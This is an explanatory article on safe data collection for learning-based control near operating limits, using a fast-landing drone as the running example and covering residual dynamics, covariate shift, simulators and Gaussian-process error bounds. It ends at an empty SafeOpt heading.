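# Safe data collection for learning to control a system near its operating limits

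## What it means to learn near a limit

In control engineering, safe exploration means collecting data to improve a model or controller while always keeping the system within its permitted states. It matters most for machines that have to work close to their physical limits, because their most useful data come from the region where mistakes do the most harm.

A drone that has to land fast is a good example. The air that its rotors push down meets the ground and changes the forces on the vehicle, increasing lift and reducing drag. Engineers have formulas for this ground effect, but they derived them for steady flow, and the flow under a landing drone is rarely steady. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict the unexplained aerodynamic force. They collected the data by having an expert pilot fly a 1.47 kg drone by hand for about 350 seconds, much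 of it between 5 cm and 1.5 m above the floor. The drone reached the ground when the controller used the learned force, but ended its landing about 13 cm too high when it didn't.

A network can learn how this air behaves from flight data, but collecting that data can require risky flights. The pilot's data covered vertical speeds from −1 to 1 m/s, with nothing between −1 and −2 m/s. To find out how the air behaves in a 2 m/s descent, somebody has to fly one without knowing whether the drone will slow down in time. The network does produce predictions for those speeds, and Shi and colleagues showed that they vary smoothly if one limits how steeply the network's output can change. But they compared only two networks at those speeds, with no measured forces, so the comparison doesn't show whether the smooth predictions are correct.

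Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) generalized the fast-landing problem in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*. The drone should collect the missing data itself without crashing, by landing a bit faster each time and eventually faster than a human pilot could.

### The system and its unknown part

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that fixes how it will move next, apart from chance and from whatever the operator does. For a drone that only goes up and down, two numbers are enough: the height q and the vertical velocity q̇. (One dot means a rate of change in time and two dots mean the rate of change of that, so q̈ is acceleration.) The *control input*, u, is what the operator can set directly, here the speed of the rotors. A *trajectory* is a course of states over time, and the word covers both the course that an engineer plans and the one that the drone really takes.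 A *feedback controller*, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a rule that takes the current state and returns a control input. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write all this in one line:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)

The next state is a function f of the current state, the input and a random disturbance w, and the engineer may know f only in part.

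Mechanical systems have more structure than this, and Liu and colleagues use it. Their model is

M(q)q̈ + C(q,q̇)q̇ + G(q) − Bu = d(q,q̇)

Here q is a list of coordinates, such as positions or joint angles. M(q) is the inertia matrix, so the first term is the familiar mass times acceleration. The second term collects the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, which appear when parts of a machine rotate or swing around one another. G(q) is gravity, and the matrix B converts the control inputs into forces. If the engineer's equations were complete, the left side would add up to zero. What remains is d, the *residual dynamics*: the part of the motion that the equations leave out. It may come from a wrong value for some known quantity or from physics that nobody wrote down. For a vertical landing the model shrinks to

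mq̈ + mg − c_T u² = d(q,q̇)

where m is the mass, g the acceleration of gravity and c_T the thrust coefficient, which engineers can measure on a test bench.

One finds d by subtraction. Suppose the 1.47 kg drone hovers just above the ground. It weighs 14.4 newtons, but the bench figures predict only 13.4 newtons of thrust at its current rotor speed. Since it isn't falling, the air must supply the other newton, so d = 1 at that height and zero speed. Every moment of flight gives one such value, and a regression through these values gives an estimate, d̂. The model is split this way because learning d should take far less data than learning the whole motion. This version is simplified in that d depends only on position and velocity, while the *Neural Lander* network also took the drone's attitude and rotor commands as inputs.

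The controller uses d̂ to cancel the expected push of the air. The leftover error, d − d̂, pushes the drone off its planned trajectory.

Doubt about d is *model uncertainty*, which more data would remove. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) distinguishes it from *noise* with a simple test. If the same experiment is run twice from the same starting state, any difference between the two trajectories is noise. A random gust is noise because no number of flights will make the next one predictable. Only model uncertainty is a reason to explore, but the safety margin has to cover both.

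The *safety set* contains the states the system is allowed to be in, and leaving it counts as a failure. For the landing, Liu and colleagues require that q̇ > −1 when q = 0, so the drone must touch down at less than 1 m/s. In their other example, a pendulum in an unknown wind, the angle must stay below 1.5 in either direction.

A system inside the safety set may be unable to stay there. A drone 10 cm above the ground and falling at 5 m/s has not crashed, so it is still in the set, but slowing to 1 m/s before it reaches the ground would require an upward acceleration of 120 m/s², about twelve times that of gravity. Schoellig and colleagues therefore tie safety to *control-invariant* sets, in which every state has some permitted input that keeps the system in the set. If every state in the set also satisfies the constraints, the system can stay safe indefinitely.

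### The exploration loop

The method of Liu and colleagues begins with a pool of candidate trajectories and a cost for each, here the landing time. The pool for the drone is

q_g(t) = e^(−Ct)(1 + Ct)(1.5 − h_g) + h_g

Each candidate starts at a height of 1.5 m and settles at h_g, which is zero for a landing. A larger C means a faster descent. On paper every one of these landings is gentle, since the planned speed falls to zero at the end. The danger lies in the gap between plan and flight. One round goes like this:

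1. Fit a model to all the data so far. At any state it gives a predicted residual force and a standard deviation.
2. Take the largest standard deviation along each candidate and multiply it by a number β, the *confidence multiplier*. The product serves as the error bound for that candidate.
3. Turn the error bound into a *tube*, a region around the planned trajectory that should contain the actual one. If the worst case in the tube stays in the safety set, the candidate counts as certified.
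4. Fly the certified candidate with the lowest cost.
5. Add the recorded data to the training set and start again.

Liu and colleagues use robust regression for the first step. This method fits the model against the worst case still consistent with the data. A Gaussian process, a regression model that also gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input, can replace it. Both methods must handle *covariate shift*, in which the states on the next trajectory have a different distribution from those in the training set, although the physics stays the same.

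In the first rounds, only small values of C pass. The planned descent reaches its top speed, (1.5 − h_g)C/e, at time 1/C. For a full landing, this speed is 0.55 m/s at C = 1 and 1.1 m/s at C = 2, so each increase in C takes the drone to speeds a little beyond those already recorded. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, the algorithm gradually reached larger values of C and stayed in the safety set throughout.

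The algorithm can certify a landing that crashes if the error bound is too small. A bound that is too large can make it reject every faster landing, so the drone repeats slow ones that add little information. The fourth step also assumes that the most aggressive safe landing is an informative one. This is plausible here because the goal is speed, but it needn't hold for other tasks.

### Why there must be a safe start

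Certifying an action means showing that it keeps the system in the safety set under every behaviour that the data and assumptions still allow. With no data and no assumptions, every behaviour is possible, including one where first touching the throttle flips the drone, so no action can be certified. Berkenkamp therefore calls a safe starting point the minimal assumption for safe learning.

A *safe starting point* is a controller, a state or a set of actions that the engineer knows to be safe before any learning. It can perform terribly. In Berkenkamp's example, a car should go as fast as possible without leaving the track, and the initial controller can stand still or drive slowly along the middle of the lane. The controller only has to be safe from the state where learning begins.

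Berkenkamp argues that starting from an initial safety guarantee does not assume the answer, because the guarantee usually covers a small region and the best trajectory runs outside it. To reach that trajectory safely, the learner must also learn things that a learner free to crash could skip, such as how to return to the known region from just beyond its edge.

The reply seems right, but a safe start is not enough either. If the force of the air could change by any amount between neighbouring speeds, a thousand safe landings at 0.5 m/s would prove nothing about landing at 0.6 m/s. Every method therefore also needs an assumption that links the states already visited to nearby ones, and the rival methods differ mostly in that assumption.

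Liu and colleagues begin with an empty training set, so their safe start depends on the model's guess before any flight. For the drone, this guess is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and β is also 1, so the error bound for the first landing is one unit of force. If the real ground effect is much stronger than that, the first "certified" landing may be a crash, and later data would come too late to prevent it.

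The starting point also limits how far safe learning can get. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the largest safe set that a learner can reach from a known safe point. The set starts with that point and grows by adding every point that would count as safe once experiments inside the current set had reduced the uncertainty, with this step repeated indefinitely. The result may be much smaller than the set of all safe points. For example, a controller setting might be safe between 1 and 2 and again between 5 and 6, but make the drone unstable in between. A learner that starts at 1.5 then has no safe way to reach 5.5, even if 5.5 is far better.

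*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) argues that SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm for tuning settings safely, and its relatives can start from a safe set of any size but have no guarantee of reaching an optimum in a separate safe region. They also need to know in advance how steeply the unknown functions can change. The algorithm in *Regret Bounds* avoids the separate-region problem but needs more safe points at the start. For linear constraints, the number of these points has to grow in proportion to the number of settings. This requirement is reasonable if an engineer already has those points, but the algorithm doesn't help if finding them is the dangerous part.

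### Neighbouring problems

Some learning methods aim for a controller that is safe only once training has ended. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, ask for a safety guarantee both during training and afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error, guarantees safety at neither stage. It chooses actions partly at random so that it eventually tries everything, including actions that would crash a real drone. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) still describes learned controllers as often lacking formal guarantees and liable to unsafe behaviour in training or in use.

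The usual solution is to train in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. But a simulator for fast landings needs an accurate model of the air near the ground, which engineers don't have. They can randomly vary the simulated physics so that the controller tolerates some mismatch between the simulator and reality, but Schoellig and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell beforehand how much this reduces performance.

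Safety during learning does not always slow the learning down. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, a learner had to balance a pole on a cart while keeping the cart's position between −1 and 2.4. They added a *safety filter*, a component that replaces a proposed action with the nearest one it can certify as safe. With the filter, the learner stayed within the limits and reached high scores in fewer interactions than without it. Because this is a small textbook system, the result shows little more than that such a gain is possible.

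For other tasks, a few failures are acceptable. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) taught a four-legged robot to jump, in a setting where failing is "undesired but not catastrophic". A successful jump gave measurements of height and motor current, while a failed one gave only the label "failure". They used both kinds of result to model where the limit was, and the robot learned to jump significantly higher than it had with manual tuning. The algorithm picks its first controller at random, which is reasonable for a robot that someone can set back on its feet but would be reckless for a drone descending at 3 m/s. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, accordingly treat crash constraints and safe optimisation as separate problems.

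Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the learner only has an incentive to respect. The weakest level includes limits on the *expected* total of violations, which permit an occasional crash if the average stays low. Liu and colleagues aim for the middle level, keeping the state in the safety set at all times with high probability. This is much stricter than requiring a high probability of safety at each moment. If a drone has a 99% chance of being safe at each of 100 moments, and the moments are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of staying safe for the whole flight.

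### Where the problem came from

Control engineers worked on unknown systems long before machine learning researchers did. Adaptive control adjusts a controller during operation, but the form of the unknown part must be known in advance, with only some parameters left open. Alexander Fel'dbaum's dual control theory, from 1960, described a controller that has to steer a system and experiment on it at the same time. Robust control sets a fixed bound on everything unknown and finds one controller that works for every case within it. This makes it cautious, and Berkenkamp notes that it stays cautious because the bound doesn't shrink as data come in. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015, let the bound shrink. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to search for the best settings with fewer experiments, and it tries only settings whose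 predicted performance stays above a threshold with high probability. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted it to drones and removed the need to specify how steeply performance can change; Stenger and colleagues credit this work with bringing safe Bayesian optimisation into control and robotics. SafeOpt scores a whole experiment and learns how the score depends on a few settings, whereas the 2019 formulation of Liu and colleagues learns the force missing from the system model, with a deep network if necessary, and uses the remaining uncertainty about that force to determine which trajectories are safe. In their 2026 tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues still list active exploration of poorly understood parts of a system, with uncertainty estimates that stay reliable as the model changes, among the directions that need work.

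## Why the needed data are the hardest to get

Close to a limit, a small error in the model is enough to cause a failure. Suppose a drone crashes if it touches down faster than 1 m/s. If the planned speed is 0.2 m/s, the drone can arrive 0.8 m/s too fast and survive, but if the planned speed is 0.9 m/s, the margin is only 0.1 m/s. Now suppose the model is wrong about the force of the air during the last half second, too late for feedback to correct the mistake. For a 1.47 kg drone, an error of 2.4 newtons would cause a crash in the slower landing, while 0.3 newtons would be enough in the faster one, so the faster plan needs a model eight times as accurate.

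Machines also get harder to model as they approach their limits. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot's battery. Its voltage drops under heavy load, so the motors deliver less torque than the controller expects, especially when the robot is working hardest.

Safe operation produces most of its data away from the system's operating limits. The pilot who flew the *Neural Lander* drone sensibly stayed within 1 m/s, so the data are densest where model errors are least dangerous.

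When a controller keeps a machine safe, the data recorded under it can be insufficient to determine how the machine works. *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post from a graduate course on feedback and learning, gives the algebra for a system whose next state is Ax + Bu, with a controller that sets u = Kx. The recorded data then reveal only the sum A + BK. For example, a system with A = 1.2 and B = 1 and another with A = 2.6 and B = 3 both halve their state at every step when K = −0.7, so no amount of data recorded under that controller can distinguish them. Under the more aggressive K = −1.5, the first system multiplies its state by −0.3 at each step and still settles, while the second multiplies its state by −1.9 and diverges. For the drone, a bench test removes this particular ambiguity, since it measures the effect of the rotors before the first flight.

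### Covariate shift and the density ratio

Statisticians call this mismatch *covariate shift*. Let x be the state and y the residual force. The training states follow a source distribution with density p_src(x), and the states on the proposed trajectory follow a target distribution with density p_trg(x). These densities differ, but the law that links y to x stays the same.

For the drone, this means that the air exerts the same force at a given height and velocity on every flight. That is only true if x contains everything that affects the force. The simplified model of Liu and colleagues leaves the rotor speed out of x. If a fast landing needs higher rotor speeds at the same height and velocity, the force may differ from the one recorded in slow flights. Fast landings would then differ from the recorded flights in how the force depends on x, as well as in the states they reach.

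The *density ratio* measures the size of the shift. Here it is always target over source:

w(x) = p_trg(x) / p_src(x)

A ratio of 10 means that a state is ten times as common on the proposed trajectory as in the training data. If e(x) is the model's error at x, then

E_trg[e(x)²] = E_src[w(x) e(x)²] ≤ W · E_src[e(x)²]

where E stands for an average and W is the largest value of w. The average squared error on the new trajectory equals the training average with every state reweighted by w. Putting W in place of w gives a bound that needs only the training error and one more number. The error theorem of Liu and colleagues for robust regression multiplies by W in the same way.

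A small example shows how fast W grows. Describe the state by a single number, scaled so that the training states follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proposed trajectory has mean m and the same spread. Dividing one density by the other gives

w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2)

At the proposed mean, x = m, the ratio is exp(m²/2), which is about 1.6, 7.4 and 90 for m = 1, 2 and 3. The ratio grows without limit to the right of the mean, so over the whole line W is infinite and the bound is useless for any m above zero, however small.

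A real trajectory doesn't cover the whole line. Cutting the target distribution off at two standard deviations on either side of its mean keeps 95% of it and makes W finite. The last column below gives the bound for a model with a root-mean-square (RMS) training error of 0.1 newtons.

| Shift m | Ratio at the proposed mean | Largest ratio W after the cut | Bound on the new RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
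| 1 | 1.6 | 13 | 0.36 N |
| 2 | 7.4 | 420 | 2.1 N |
| 3 | 90 | 38,000 | 20 N |

For m = 3, the bound allows an error larger than the drone's weight of 14.4 newtons, so no planner could use it to certify a landing.

More dimensions make this worse, because the ratios of independent coordinates multiply. The full state of a quadrotor has 12 numbers. If each shifts by only one standard deviation, the ratio at the proposed mean is exp(6), or about 400. One also has to estimate the ratio from data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this task as ill-posed in high dimensions and notes that errors in the estimate invalidate guarantees that depend on it.

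### Why a good test score proves little

The bound describes the worst case, and a model may extrapolate much better. Engineers would normally check this by testing the model on data they held back from training. But if those data come from the same safe flights, they have the same gap.

Suppose, in the example above, that the model is perfect up to x = 3 and wrong by 5 newtons beyond it. Only 0.135% of the training states lie beyond 3, so the RMS error on safe data is 0.18 newtons. A test set of 500 independent states has about an even chance of containing no states beyond 3, and the measured error is then zero. On the trajectory with m = 3, half of the states lie beyond 3 and the RMS error is 3.5 newtons.

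Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for control. They bounded how much worse a controller optimised on a learned model can perform than any other controller. Apart from a term for imperfect optimisation, the bound is proportional to the training error times the average of the two controllers' largest density ratios. The bound is tight, meaning that the loss is that large in some systems.

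They also explain why the bad case is likely in practice. Where data are scarce, the model can badly underestimate costs, and nothing in the data corrects the error. An optimiser minimises predicted cost, so it tends to send the system into those regions. When planning a landing, it may therefore choose a descent that looks best only because the model is wrong about the air.

Ross and Bagnell address this problem by running the new controller on the real system, adding the resulting data to the training set and fitting the model again. Half of the new data come from the current controller and half from a fixed exploration distribution. This removes the learned controller's ratio from their guarantee, and the method worked on a simulated helicopter. But a drone using this method has to make bad landings to learn about them. Safe exploration also refits the model repeatedly, but it requires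 each flight to be certified safe beforehand.

A model trained for one manoeuvre can make another worse, so a good result on landing is weak evidence about take-off. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares a standard controller with and without a *Neural Lander* correction learned from 40,000 data points. The correction cut the landing error from 2.20 m to 0.57 m but raised the take-off error from 0.13 m to 0.24 m. The paper proposes a competing method, so its version of *Neural Lander* may not be the best possible one.

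The obvious response is to move in small steps. Liu and colleagues note that W can be very large for a trajectory far from the data, and that choosing the next trajectory close to the data limits W. In the one-dimensional example, a step of m = 0.5 gives a W of about 3.2 after the same cut, and six such steps reach m = 3. If the learner pools equal amounts of data from each stage, W for the last step is below 20, compared with 38,000 for a single jump. With the same training error as before, the bound on the force error is then about 0.44 newtons. This approach requires five intermediate flights, each of which must be safe, and it works only if a safe route to the goal exists.

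### Each flight depends on the last

The calculation so far assumes that the proposed trajectory was fixed before anyone saw the data, but in the exploration loop the planner uses the data to choose it.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this situation *feedback covariate shift*. They had protein design in mind, where a model trained on known proteins proposes new ones, but their definition fits the drone as well:

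1. Draw training inputs independently from one distribution and measure their outputs.
2. Let the resulting data determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. Draw the next input from that new distribution and measure its output under the same law as before.

Here the target distribution depends on which measurements were collected, whereas in ordinary covariate shift it is independent of the training data.

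Choosing the option with the best prediction can favour errors in one direction. For example, a planner might choose among ten candidate landings that would all touch down at the same speed. The model's speed predictions are unbiased, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. If the planner picks the landing with the lowest predicted speed, that prediction is on average 0.15 m/s too low. This selection effect alone can exceed a margin of 0.1 m/s.

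The definition by Fannjiang and colleagues covers a single round. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend it to many rounds, where each new input may depend on everything measured before. They warn that such shifts can accumulate until standard uncertainty estimates become unreliable. After the second drone flight, the training set mixes states that earlier versions of the model helped select.

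Measurements from a single flight are not independent. Shi and colleagues trained their network on one continuous trajectory, recording the drone's motion 100 times a second. A drone descending at 1 m/s moves only 1 cm between measurements, so neighbouring ones contain nearly the same information. Thirty-five thousand rows of data may therefore contain far fewer independent observations. Liu and colleagues' theorem assumes that training states are drawn independently from one distribution, but their own exploration loop does not produce such states.

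Prinster and colleagues use the known selection rule to compute the density ratios and correct for the shift. In a computer experiment, the learner can often choose x exactly, but a drone's planner can only choose a desired trajectory, and the states the drone visits also depend on the unknown force. The density ratios therefore depend partly on the force that the flight is meant to measure.

### Which data does safety require?

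A learner may not need to know the whole region near the limit. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) asked how much of it a controller must learn to stay safe. A pair of a state and an action is *viable* if the action leads to a state from which the system can still avoid failure forever. They added a learned constraint to a given controller, which replaces the controller's action with the nearest action the constraint permits.

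Suppose the controller commands 10 newtons of thrust, but the drone needs at least 12 to stop in time. The constraint must permit 12 newtons, the nearest viable action, and forbid everything from 8 up to but not including 12. Otherwise an unsafe thrust could be chosen, because every thrust in that range is at least as close to 10 as 12 is. Massiani and colleagues call these unsafe nearby actions the *critical set*. The constraint can wrongly permit 5 newtons or wrongly forbid 15 without doing any harm, because 12 is closer to 10 than either.

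A constraint that permits the best viable actions provably produces the right controller wherever failure can still be avoided if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. It doesn't have to be accurate elsewhere.

A test of the idea used a simulated hovering vehicle with one state variable and one control input. The learner started with a cautious constraint and followed the given controller wherever the current constraint allowed it. After 20 episodes and 196 samples, its estimate of the viable set was 43% too small. Yet its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the input range on average, and by 10% at most. When the controller instead chose actions at random, the learner had to recover nearly the whole viable set, because any action might come up.

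This is good news about the amount of data needed, but not about where the data lie, because every action in the critical set is unsafe by definition. The learner in the first experiment entered the failure set four times while finding out which actions to exclude. A drone that must never crash has to rule out such actions without trying them, using data from safe flights and assumptions about the physics. The critical set also moves when the controller changes, which happens every round if the controller keeps getting more aggressive. Massiani and colleagues leave open how this affects the number of samples required.

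### Can a simulator supply the data?

It may still be possible to collect the dangerous data in a simulator without an accurate model of the air near the ground, because robots have coped surprisingly well with inaccurate models. Aljalbout and colleagues cite racing drones that beat human champions using controllers trained largely in simulation.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, make a good case for this approach with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They write safety as a function h(q), called a control barrier function, which is positive in safe positions and zero at the boundary. For obstacle avoidance, h is the distance to the obstacle. During training, a filter changes the robot's proposed velocity v as little as possible so that

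∇h(q) · v ≥ −α h(q)

where ∇h(q) is the direction in which h grows fastest and α is a positive constant. In this case the rule limits the speed of approach to α times the remaining distance. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 2 m away, but only at 0.5 m/s from half a metre. The learner also loses reward whenever the filter has to intervene, so it gradually learns to propose safe actions itself.

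The walking controllers trained in 4,096 parallel simulations and then ran on the real robot without further training or a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have driven it into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 m high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a controller trained without the safety terms.

A simpler navigation task shows what the filter and the reward each contributed. In 1,000 random simulated tests, training with both gave a success rate of 99.0% with the filter running and 92.7% without it. Training with the reward alone gave 91.9%, and training with the filter alone gave 98.8% with the filter running but only 38.7% without it. The controller's safety without the filter therefore came mostly from the reward. Even the best version without a filter had a failure rate of about 7%, which is impressive for a learned controller but too high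 for a drone that must not crash.

The humanoid task also differs from fast landing because its designers knew what a collision was and how the relevant distance changed with velocity, even though the robot's full motion is complicated. Yang and colleagues specified the barriers by hand, using distances to obstacles and the position of a foot relative to a stair. Whether a landing drone can stop in time, however, depends on the unknown force itself.

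Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap in dynamics as the average difference between simulated and real motion, over the states and actions that occur on the real machine. Like the error on held-out data, this average can be small while the error near the limit is large. Measuring the gap near the limit requires real data from there, because the gap is a comparison with real motion. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a controller can do well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors, the same problem Ross and Bagnell found with learned models.

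Randomising the simulator helps only if its variations cover the real system. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the real safety cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a penalty for the gap between simulation and reality. The penalty multiplies the gap at each step by γL/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before, and L measures how sharply future costs change with the state. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the factor is 99. If the simulated physics is slightly wrong, the real robot can therefore break a constraint that held in simulation.

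Neither L nor the gap is known in advance, and estimating them takes data from the real system. The algorithm of As and colleagues instead runs many randomised simulators and treats disagreement between their predictions as a warning. It kept two real robots within their safety limits without any real training data, which is strong evidence that the idea can work. However, its guarantee covers only the expected total cost and assumes that the mismatch between the simulators and reality is limited. If every simulator uses the same steady-flow formula for ground effect, their predictions for a fast landing may agree but still be wrong.

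Engineers can improve a simulator by adding a learned correction, such as the one Aljalbout and colleagues describe for the forces on fast quadrotors. But such a correction is learned from real flights, so someone still has to collect the data. The landing experiments of Liu and colleagues have this limitation too. Their simulator takes its "true" aerodynamics from a network that Shi and colleagues trained on the pilot's flights. In any full landing with C above about 1.8, the planned descent exceeds 1 m/s, and the network had no data at those speeds. A safe landing in the simulator is therefore weak evidence that a real drone would survive it.

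## Error bounds from Gaussian processes

A density ratio gives no useful error bound for states that never occur in the training data. Gaussian processes can bound the error there too, because they instead assume that the unknown function is smooth, so neighbouring states have similar forces. The engineer has to specify how smooth the function is, and the bound can fail if this is wrong.

### How a Gaussian process predicts

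Suppose an engineer wants to know the residual force f(x) on a drone at descent speed x. A *Gaussian process* (GP) treats the forces at all speeds, before any flight, as random quantities with a joint normal distribution and mean zero. The *kernel* k(x, x′) is the covariance of the forces at x and x′, so it sets how strongly a measurement at one speed affects the prediction at another. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

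k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the *length scale*. With this kernel the force at any speed has a standard deviation of 1 newton before the first measurement. Forces one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and forces two length scales apart have a correlation of 0.14.

The engineer then measures the force at speeds x₁ to x_t and gets the noisy values y₁ to y_t. Conditioning the joint normal distribution on these values gives a new mean and variance at every speed:

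μ(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

The vector k_t(x) holds the covariances between x and each measured speed, and the matrix K_t holds those among the measured speeds. The assumed noise variance is λ, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its original value, k(x, x), minus the amount that the measurements explain.

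The second formula doesn't contain y, so the standard deviation depends on where the engineer measured but not on the measured values. The engineer can therefore work out before a flight how much it would reduce the uncertainty. But if the force suddenly doubles at 1.2 m/s, the standard deviation at 1.3 m/s is the same as if nothing unusual had happened, unless the engineer changes the kernel.

The formulas also take more computation as the number of measurements grows. The matrix has one row and one column per measurement, so the 35,000 measurements from the *Neural Lander* flight would give it 1.2 billion entries.

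With a single noise-free measurement at x₁, the formulas shrink to

μ(x) = k(x, x₁) y₁ and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)²

Say the measurement was at 1 m/s and the next landing will reach 1.5 m/s. With a length scale of 1 m/s, the kernel value is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.47 newtons. With a length scale of 2 m/s, these become 0.97 and 0.25.

| Distance from the measurement | σ with ℓ = 1 m/s | σ with ℓ = 2 m/s |
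|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.47 N | 0.25 N |
| 1 m/s | 0.80 N | 0.47 N |
| 2 m/s | 0.99 N | 0.80 N |

Both columns use the same data, but doubling the length scale nearly halves the uncertainty at 0.5 m/s. A single measurement can't show which length scale is right. Engineers often fit the length scale to their data, but a drone flown cautiously provides data only on slow flight.

### From a standard deviation to an error bound

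A planner needs a guarantee of the form

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x)

where β is the confidence multiplier. If nature had drawn the force at random from the assumed normal distribution, β = 2 would hold at any one speed with a probability of about 95%. But the force of the air is a fixed function and only the measurement noise is random. A proof therefore has to assume something about the function itself, and the usual assumption is a limit on its *RKHS norm*.

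This norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. Take a function made of copies of the kernel centred at different points, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). Its norm ‖f‖ is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A single bump of height 3 has norm 3. A function that rises and dips within a short distance needs large coefficients of opposite sign, so it has a larger norm than a single bump of the same height. The functions with finite norm, including limits of such sums, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and the norm is called the RKHS norm. For the squared-exponential kernel, a function with norm B can't be steeper than B/ℓ anywhere.

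For one noise-free measurement, the error bound takes only a few lines to prove. In this space, the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel centred at x. The prediction error, f(x) − k(x, x₁) f(x₁), is therefore the inner product of f with

k(·, x) − k(x, x₁) k(·, x₁)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most ‖f‖ times the norm of this expression. The square of that norm is 1 − 2k(x, x₁)² + k(x, x₁)², which equals σ²(x). So |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ σ(x), and without noise the multiplier is ‖f‖.

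If the engineer knows that the norm is at most 2, the error at a distance of 0.5 m/s is at most 0.94 newtons with ℓ = 1 and 0.49 newtons with ℓ = 2. The bound is tight. If the measured force was zero, some function with norm 2 differs from the prediction by the full amount. An engineer who wrongly assumes ℓ = 2 may therefore plan for about half the error that can occur.

Raising the norm limit doesn't necessarily correct this mistake, because the norm depends on the kernel. A bump shaped like the kernel with ℓ = 1 has norm 1 under that kernel but an infinite norm under the kernel with ℓ = 2, so no finite limit makes the theorem apply when the second kernel is used.

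Noise adds a second term to the multiplier. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ when

β_t = B + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B is an upper limit on the norm of f, and R measures the size of the noise, whose extreme values must be no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The *maximum information gain* γ_{t−1} is the most information that any t − 1 measurements could provide about the function. The bound has two terms because the error is split into a part that would remain even if the measurements were exact, which is at most Bσ(x), and a part due to noise, which the square-root term bounds. The theorem also requires the noise variance in the GP formulas to be slightly above 1, whatever the real noise is.

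The guarantee covers every input and every round at the same time, as safe exploration requires. A planner searches many candidates for one whose worst case looks safe. If the bound held with 95% probability at each input separately, it would fail at 500 of 10,000 candidates on average. The search favours candidates whose safety is overestimated, and the planner's earlier choices affect the later data, so a guarantee for one fixed candidate or data set isn't enough.

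Earlier proofs gave multipliers that were far too large to use. SafeOpt originally relied on a bound with

β_t = √(2B² + 300 γ_{t−1} ln³(t/δ))

For B = 2, noise of at most 1, an information gain of 3, δ = 0.01 and t = 20, this comes to about 630, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives 6.1.

The information gain is still awkward, since it refers to the most informative measurements anyone could have made and is hard to calculate. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derived a bound that one can evaluate from the actual measurements. For a noise variance λ below 1, it is

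β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The determinant grows as the measurements cover more of the input space, and a computer can calculate it directly. A nearly identical formula follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's earlier doctoral thesis.

This multiplier is usable but can still be large. Suppose B = 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 newtons (so R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01), and δ = 0.01. After one measurement, β is 5.7. With ℓ = 1, the error bound 0.5 m/s away from that measurement is 2.7 newtons. This is looser than the bound without the measurement, because B = 2 already limits the force to 2 newtons in either direction. The error bound becomes informative only when enough nearby measurements make σ small.

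Part of this width comes from the βσ form itself. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) uses convex optimisation to find the highest and lowest values that any function within the norm limit can take without contradicting the data. This requires a hard limit on the noise. In one test with measurements on a grid, this interval was 20 units wide on average, while the GP interval was 1,090. Doubling the assumed norm limit nearly doubled the GP interval but widened the optimal one by only a fifth. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, also move away from scaling the standard deviation. However, their global bounds concern the *expected* highest and lowest values, and planning requires a limit that holds for the specific function being learned.

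### SafeOpt

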